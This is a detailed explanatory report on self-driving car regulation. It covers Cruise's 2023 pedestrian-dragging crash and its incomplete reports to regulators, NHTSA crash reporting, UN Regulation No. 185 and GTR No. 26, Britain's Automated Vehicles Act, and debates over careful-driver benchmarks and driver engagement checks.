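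The car had waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Its remote assistance team connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, so nobody could tell it in time to stay where it was. Koopman argues that a short wait for a remote assistant is justified after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Fortune (2024) reported that it is still unclear what the team saw. One agent had told a Cruise interviewer that they saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps, but the outside investigators learned of this agent only after mass layoffs at the company and never got to interview them.

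### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise (2024) published the inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. An engineer reported the dragging in a company-wide message at 3:45 am on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials.

By then, managers were preoccupied with news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging, and by morning they also had a 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging. They planned to play the full video for the regulators and let it "speak for itself".

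| Audience | What Cruise showed or wrote | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended before the dragging | Left out |
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | The full video, paused at the impact and never resumed | Not mentioned; Cruise sent the full video later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), meeting on 3 October | Disputed: probably the full video, with connection problems | Not mentioned |
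| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The full video | Discussed |
| NHTSA, one-day report | A written account | Left out |
| NHTSA, ten-day report | The same account, with "no updates" | Left out |
| NHTSA, report of 3 November | A revised account | Included |

Two employees recalled the presenter telling the DMV that the car went to a "minimal risk condition". This was the correct technical term for the manoeuvre, but listeners could not have learned from it that a woman was under the car.

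NHTSA's form required the written reports to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some Cruise staff believed that it covered only the collision. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and senior staff reviewed it. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal filed the report without a lawyer's review.

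NHTSA was able to detect the omission because it had both the report and the video. It could make this comparison routine by having an auditor watch recordings of a random sample of crashes, list every impact and movement, and check that the company's report includes them all.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the public, but did not find that anyone intended to mislead. That conclusion looks generous now, because ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's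 Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

### Penalties for the report, not the crash

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave several grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut almost a quarter of its staff.

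Three fines followed in 2024:

- **California Public Utilities Commission, $112,500.** Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- **NHTSA, $1.5 million.** NHTSA's *Consent Order* also made Cruise report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.
- **US Attorney's Office, $500,000.** The office agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

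These penalties total about $2.1 million, all for incomplete or false information rather than for the driving. The most useful part of the settlements may be a less prominent condition in NHTSA's order, under which Cruise had to disclose its safety measures and their thresholds, including the results that would require it to shrink its operations. Koopman later asked something similar of Waymo over the school buses.

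In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and resources the business would need (GM, 2024). The crash was probably not the only reason, since robotaxis were already expensive before it.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

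### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, required the reports that Cruise got wrong. It requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2023, companies had to report serious crashes within a day and send an update on the tenth day.

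NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if property damage exceeds $1,000, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed. Analysts who compare report counts from before and after June 2025 could therefore mistake the rule change for an improvement in safety.

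The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, because it collects information from the public. In March, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) described the renewal as an extension. In May, its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) requested a three-year "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed in between. NHTSA says the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety.

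Outsiders can see from the published reports which companies' vehicles crashed, where, and roughly how badly. They can't calculate a crash rate without mileage, which the order does not collect. Waymo publishes its mileage, but many companies don't. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their written accounts as confidential, as Tesla has done. Public accounts may also be incomplete. After reviewing its old filings, Cruise added details about its driving system's role to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes.

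The order also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA's investigation of how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians started from four incidents. Two were reported under the order, and the other two, in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks, came from public sources. A Waymo that passes a school bus without touching anyone would not appear in the data either.

### The UN data recorder

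UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, from 2026, requires a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record. One is a timestamped log of events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain and beginning a fallback response. The other is a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. The guidance later became an annex to the regulation.

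Camera images are mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the Cruise crash, these images would have started while the woman was crossing the car's lane and the car was speeding up. They would have covered both collisions and about five seconds of the dragging, but not the last 1.8 seconds of it or the place where the car stopped. Cruise's early video was also 14 seconds long, but it ended before the dragging. With a fixed window, the company cannot choose where the video starts and ends. The choice of camera still matters, because a forward view alone would not have shown the woman's legs.

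A recorder stores this material only when something triggers it. A common trigger is the change in a vehicle's speed on impact, but this works badly for collisions with pedestrians. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 30 km/h and carries them along, the impact slows the car by only about 1.1 km/h (30 × 70 ÷ 1,870). A rule that protects pedestrians therefore needs another trigger for these collisions.

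Near misses are even harder to record. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a recording trigger based on time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal alongside a separate position paper from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations. Such a trigger would give investigators more data on mistakes that hurt nobody, but it could also store many harmless moments in dense traffic.

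### Reporting serious occurrences in service

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after approval and report serious occurrences to the authorities. The UN rules rely more on this monitoring, the safety case and the company's safety management than on tests with strict pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation. Poor reporting would therefore weaken these rules more than it would weaken a system of fixed tests.

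Regulators are still defining which occurrences count as serious. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, in October 2026 Britain told the UN working group that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent, and the European Commission asked for objective, measurable classes. The Commission also wants findings to lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. Britain noted that the rules do not require a record of remote termination. It also raised questions about what a vehicle must record and report after it reaches a minimal risk condition.

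### Whether the record would explain the decision

According to Doherty's *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021), the UN group that designed the recorder wanted data that could "establish the cause of any crash". The British transport consultancy TRL expects the recorder to show who was in control and whether the system followed the correct procedure when it began a fallback response.

In the Cruise case, the car could have passed that check. It detected a collision, classified it as a side impact and then followed the procedure its designers intended for many such impacts by pulling over. Investigators found the misclassification because Cruise kept far more than a minimum record, including how the software had classified and tracked the woman from moment to moment. From these logs, they could see that the software last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact.

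An end-to-end system might have no such classification to store. The UN recorder would still show that the car braked late and drove on, which is enough to test a company's account. To find out why, investigators would have to rerun the model with changed inputs, as researchers did with Alpamayo. Cruise's logs showed that the software predicted the woman would clear the lane, but even they did not show which features of her movement or the training data made that learned prediction so confident.

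### Britain names who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. A company that wants the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving must become the vehicle's "authorised self-driving entity". The company is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

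If the vehicle needs someone who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity ends if the vehicle asks the user-in-charge to take over and the time to do so runs out. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, including insurance. A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator.

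The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties where a death or serious injury is involved. Senior managers who consented to the offence can be guilty too. Cruise's first two reports would be an obvious test of what "withhold" means. A company could still argue, as Cruise employees did, that it had hidden nothing because it had sent the full video.

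Most of this system is not yet operating. In June 2025 the government moved the start of small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. It planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company is yet an authorised self-driving entity and no user-in-charge has the immunity.

### Citing a car without a driver

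The United States has no national equivalent. NHTSA regulates vehicles, states regulate driving, and courts divide liability after a crash, as the jury did in the Benavides case. An injured person there may have to prove negligence or a defect. In Britain, under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims of accidents caused by self-driving cars and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

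California long had difficulty even issuing traffic tickets to driverless cars. In September 2025, San Bruno police stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours.

Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine. Its main value is as evidence that the DMV can use to look for patterns and restrict or suspend a permit. Acting on the permit suits software better than a fine of a few hundred dollars, since one fault can affect every car in a fleet. But the DMV will learn only about violations that an officer notices. After the 2023 crash, the police report cited the Nissan's driver and the injured pedestrian for traffic violations. Koopman thinks the Cruise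 car may also have broken the law by accelerating towards the crosswalk, which an officer would be unlikely to discover without the car's data.

### The responsibility gap

A law can decide who is legally accountable without settling who deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour, but the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to do either. He concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm such a machine causes.

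Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility includes several practices, such as demanding an explanation, blaming someone and requiring them to improve, and that these can still work when the technology is unpredictable. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats a self-driving car as acting under the supervision of people who can monitor and update it. On his account, it is natural to look to those people for responsibility.

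Most of the Cruise case supports the critics, because neither failure depended on unpredictable learning. People decided that the car should be able to move after a collision without human approval, and people left the dragging out of the reports.

The learned prediction is a better candidate for a responsibility gap, since nobody at Cruise wrote a rule telling the car to accelerate towards this woman. But engineers let the car speed up based on such predictions, and they could have made it slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, regardless of the model's confidence. Matthias's argument is stronger for an error that reasonable testing would not have revealed and no simple safeguard would have contained. In that case, a company can still compensate the victim and correct the software, but blaming any particular engineer may be unfair.

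## The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two instruments that set out what a manufacturer has to prove before it can sell a self-driving car: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes them as the first global regulatory framework for Levels 3 to 5. Because the instruments rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass marks, manufacturers and authorities still have to work out what counts as safe enough.

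### Two treaties

The Forum adopted two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government investigates if something goes wrong.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
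| Vehicles | Cars, buses, goods vehicles and some quadricycles | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Who checks compliance | An approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law assigns, including the manufacturer |
| What it means for governments | Those applying it recognise each other's approvals | They start the process of adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why they cannot |
| When it takes effect | About the end of January 2027 | When a country puts it into national law |

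Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted and take effect at the end of a six-month period unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object before then. A country can accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. The rules were earlier expected to take effect within about a month of the June vote, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

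Mutual recognition makes it important that authorities interpret the regulation in the same way. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, the car can be sold in other countries too.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The first requirement is a safety management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control risk throughout a product's life. Under the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment and the ways it involves staff. An audit like this can find problems that a test drive doesn't reveal. For example, an organisation chart would have shown an auditor in 2018 that Uber had no safety division.

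The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Since simulation can cover far more situations than the other two, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation results are credible. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, this requirement in the January 2026 draft also covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. An authority may choose to run its own confirmatory tests.

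After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report serious occurrences, and every vehicle must carry the data recorder. Bennett Jones adds that the system cannot rely on learning that modifies it in real time, so developers have to release changes, such as a new way of merging, as software updates.

The text also has requirements for the driving itself. The January draft included these:

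- The system's driving "shall not cause collisions".
- It must comply with traffic rules where it operates.
- After a collision, the vehicle stays where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move.

The Alliance objects that the last rule seems to assume such an agent will arrive quickly. That objection is fair for a minor collision on a remote road, but the rule addresses what went wrong in the Cruise crash, when the car moved again after the impact.

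The regulators are still deciding how far good management can replace tests of the product. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" covering training data, model development, testing and changes to the model. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that this system would remove the need for AI-specific product tests and for approving a model again after an update. That would save a lot of work, but a retrained detector can get worse even if everyone followed the procedure. The proposal also conflicts with Fernández Llorca and Gómez's view that a substantially changed vehicle must meet all its safety requirements again.

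Britain has also pointed out that a company that sells the same driving system to several carmakers might want approval for the system alone, so that authorities don't repeat the work for every vehicle. In its paper, Britain warns that the requirements may be hard to divide, that companies could withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

### How careful is a careful driver?

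The system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Nobody can test a system against this standard without first deciding how such a driver behaves.

The draft guidance leaves that decision to the manufacturer, which should explain how it determines and applies the standard. GlobalAutoRegs records a British proposal from May that distinguishes two approaches. One compares the system with a reference driver, and the other starts from the behaviour expected of a good driver. The July wording does not presume that either is better, and it lets a manufacturer combine them. It also warns that anyone using data on the driving population must select and interpret them properly.

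UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, includes a model of a reference driver. The modelled driver notices a car cutting in once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches its maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², after another 0.6 seconds.

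Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 70 km/h cuts in. The difference is 8.33 m/s.

- In the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 4.5 metres.
- At full braking, it shrinks by 2.4 metres before the speeds match.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres. If the automated car hits a vehicle that cut in 20 metres ahead, it has done worse than the model driver. If the vehicle cut in 10 metres ahead, the model driver would have crashed too. Adding half a second to the model driver's reaction time would increase the gap it needs by over four metres.

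This is a usable test, but it covers only three kinds of motorway event: a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking. It also measures competence better than care. In the Cruise crash, the woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. A driver with the reaction times in Regulation No. 157 would not have started braking by then, whereas the Cruise software sent its braking command after about half a second. The robotaxi therefore reacted faster than the model driver, but a careful driver would probably have slowed down several seconds earlier, on seeing someone in the crosswalk. A behaviour-based requirement could include this, for example by limiting speed when approaching an occupied crosswalk.

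A third option is to compare crash rates, but this takes a long time for the most serious crashes. If careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. At four million miles a week, that would take 75 weeks, and the company would probably change the software several times in that period. The crash rate for all drivers is also too easy a target, because it includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

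The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, a month or two after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Is the user ready to take over?

Some automated driving systems depend on a fallback user, a person who may do other things while the car drives but must take over on request. Under the regulation, the car monitors whether this user is available while it is driving. The January draft used the words "awake" and "correctly seated", which the Alliance wanted the text to define. Before handing over control, the car must also establish that the user is "suitably engaged".

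The criteria for this in the June 2026 text include touching the steering wheel and, in the wording that GlobalAutoRegs records, looking at "the" area relevant to the driving task. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, proposed changing both. Instead of touching the wheel, users would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls, and they could look at several relevant areas. They would also have to have responded appropriately to the handover.

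| Criterion | How a car might check it | Who could pass without being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the steering wheel (June text) | Touch or torque sensor | A driver reading a message with one hand on the wheel |
| Gaze on the relevant area (June text) | Cabin camera that tracks the eyes | A driver who looks at an obstacle but expects the car to brake |
| Position to operate the controls (proposed) | Seat sensor and cabin camera | A driver who is sitting upright and daydreaming |
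| Appropriate response (proposed) | Comparison of the driver's steering and braking with what the road requires | A driver who holds the wheel steady on a straight, empty road |

The change to the gaze criterion is sensible. A driver who is about to change lanes should look in the mirrors, and a system that accepts gaze toward only one area could count this as inattention. Replacing wheel contact is less clearly an improvement. Contact is a poor sign of attention, as the Autopilot crashes showed, but it is easy to measure. The phrase "in a physical position" could cover anyone in the driver's seat with their arms free.

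The requirement for an appropriate response is the most valuable of the three because it concerns what the driver does. Autonomous Vehicle International notes that no current technology can determine whether someone's mind is on driving, although a car can monitor gaze, head posture and hands. Correcting the steering in a bend is better evidence of attention than looking at the bend. To make the requirement testable, the countries would have to specify which responses count and how quickly drivers must make them.

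The same group submitted a set of proposals on the rest of the handover, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists. Together they would produce roughly this sequence:

1. The car may tell the user in advance to get ready. This does not start the handover.
2. When the handover starts, the car stops films or other activities that it provides and allows only while it is driving itself.
3. It gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration until the handover ends. If the user doesn't respond in the expected time, the signals become stronger or more frequent.
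4. As the user takes control, the car gradually reduces its own. It may increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely.
5. If the user isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car stops the handover and brings itself to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked to drive, it may carry on driving instead.

When there is too little time for a handover, the car would have to go straight to the mitigated risk condition. This matters because some drivers need many times longer than others to take over.

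The second step has a gap because it applies only to activities that the vehicle provides or enables. It would pause a film on the dashboard but not one on the user's own phone.

A check on engagement can accept a user who is not ready to drive or reject one who is. The Alliance points out that driver monitoring works less well in some lighting and with some eyewear. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 handovers, and the user is not ready in 500 of them. A strict check that detects 90% of unready users but rejects 3% of ready ones lets 50 unready people drive and causes 285 unnecessary stops. A lenient check that detects 60% of unready users and rejects 0.5% of ready ones lets 200 unready people drive and causes about 48 unnecessary stops. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so a regulator would need to limit both errors, preferably with separate results for people who wear glasses.

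FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on such users. It adds that a vehicle's ability to drive itself doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely.

### Requirements without a matching check

In October 2026 Britain compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. It found requirements with no provision on how the authority should assess them, assessment provisions with no matching requirement, and parts where the two don't correspond directly.

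If a requirement has no assessment provision, authorities may check it differently. One might ask for a track test, while another might accept a paragraph in the safety case. A manufacturer could also fail an assessment on something the regulation never required, if the assessment has no matching requirement. In its paper, Britain asks whether to keep section 8, align it with the rest, simplify it, remove it or move its contents elsewhere.

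A second British paper lists more specific faults. The term "area of operation" has no definition, although the January draft used it to determine which traffic rules a car must obey. The regulation deals with transparency partly by requiring manufacturers to give users information, but it is unclear how an authority should assess that information. These look like drafting errors that the countries can correct, and Britain found them before the regulation took effect. But corrections may be slow, since the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments and has until January 2029 to deliver the last drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

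The first meeting of this second phase starts in The Hague on 7 December, and its topics include remote assistance and end-to-end systems. Japan has since reported a common view among governments and industry that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems, and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) adds that Japan still wants to explore explainability as a basis for finding the causes of failures.

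### Signs of danger before a crash

Crashes are rare, so authorities would like to see from ordinary driving whether a fleet is becoming less safe. Safety performance indicators are meant to show this. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as injuries, and leading indicators count possible precursors such as near misses. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs separates safety performance indicators from those a company uses to judge its own safety management.

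The European Commission presented a test of leading indicators in October. It used SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of everyday driving in the United States, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score was the area under the curve, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

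| Indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | 0.832 |

Plain distance did better than time to collision, which also takes speed into account. One likely reason is that time to collision is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are only three metres apart.

These are good scores for such simple measures, but they don't allow an authority to identify individual dangerous drives. An indicator that scores 0.88 might catch 80% of crashes while flagging about 20% of normal driving. If one recording in 10,000 contains a crash, a million recordings contain 100, and the indicator would flag 80 of them along with almost 200,000 harmless ones. The indicator is more useful for comparing one month with the next. A sudden rise in close following after a software update would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody had crashed.

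SHRP2 also recorded human drivers. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can follow more closely than a person at the same risk, so a distance that indicates danger for a human driver may not indicate danger for the car. A system could also keep a safe distance from other vehicles and still drive past school buses. The Commission plans to extend the work to other datasets and collect data in the field.

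Another Commission proposal would require manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The San Francisco power cut, when many Waymo cars requested help at once, shows why an indicator for individual cars would not be enough.

### Safety cases or pass marks

The UN drafters centred the rules on a structured argument instead of setting one pass mark for all automated vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with "a single, bright-line performance metric". A robotaxi in a city and a lorry on a motorway face different hazards, so a fixed test that suits one may be useless for the other. Manufacturers can also tune a vehicle to a known test, as the International Transport Forum warned.

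When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR, the carmakers' alliance and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) agreed that its main weakness was the lack of objective criteria for the comparison with a careful human driver, but they wanted different responses to it.

The Alliance supported the GTR but argued that parts of it could not become American safety standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. It called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, since sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. It also objected that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough. It would prefer US officials to audit documents instead of approving a safety case before deployment, and it wants manufacturers to be able to use in-house reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the developers.

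Consumer Reports wants independent assessment because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asks companies to report miles driven and whether a vehicle was using remote assistance, which would have helped outsiders judge Waymo's school-bus record. In its December 2024 survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. The survey also found that 59% strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to show that a vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver does.

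The Alliance is right that an authority can't apply a standard consistently if nobody knows how to measure it. But its preferred alternative, the absence of "unreasonable risk", is no easier to measure. The Alliance also objects to some of the most specific provisions, such as the staff qualifications. It has a good reason to object to the qualifications, because what matters is whether the simulation predicts real driving. Its position would leave manufacturers considerable freedom to define safety and to judge whether they have achieved it.

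Consumer Reports has the stronger argument on independent review. Cruise left the dragging out of two short reports, and a safety case gives a company many more opportunities to leave something out. An outside reviewer can ask for the missing evidence. Reviewers also need a threshold to apply, because without one, two independent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same car.

Fixed tests and safety cases can also work together. The UN already uses fixed tests for automatic emergency braking, and in November 2026 the group responsible agreed to prioritise testing it with pedestrians at night. The group is discussing which lighting, scenarios and dummies to use, and new rules are due in September 2028. Similar tests could set a minimum for automated vehicles, with separate results for children and road workers, while the safety case covers situations that no fixed list can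 include. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, also favours performance requirements over detailed prescriptions. A vision test would be a performance requirement if it set the required result and let the manufacturer choose the sensors.

### The EU, the United States and China

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The EU's AI Act of 2024 can class AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle as high-risk, but it exempts vehicles from most of the duties that normally follow, because they have their own approval system. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles. Postponing the high-risk duties, as the Commission proposed in November 2025, would therefore make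 little direct difference to carmakers.

This arrangement avoids two sets of paperwork for one car, but the Act's principles apply to a driving system only after someone has translated them again, this time into vehicle rules. For example, the Act requires training data to be representative and as free of errors as possible. A vehicle rule based on that requirement would still need to specify how many pedestrians annotators may miss and how to count the missed ones.

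US support for the UN rules does not make them American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to begin a national process and may adopt only parts of a GTR. For now, NHTSA is preparing only its voluntary guidance, which may also cover safety cases and safety management. It has also withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles that it proposed in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports this withdrawal and a proposal to adapt brake standards to cars without pedals. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) asks for views on exemptions for commercial deployment. These steps would make unusual vehicles easier to sell, but none requires a company to show that its software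 drives as well as a careful person.

China seems to be turning the UN text into binding national rules more directly. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that China's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If those provisions include numerical limits, carmakers elsewhere could use them as a reference, since a company that sells the same car in several countries has to design it to meet the strictest rules.
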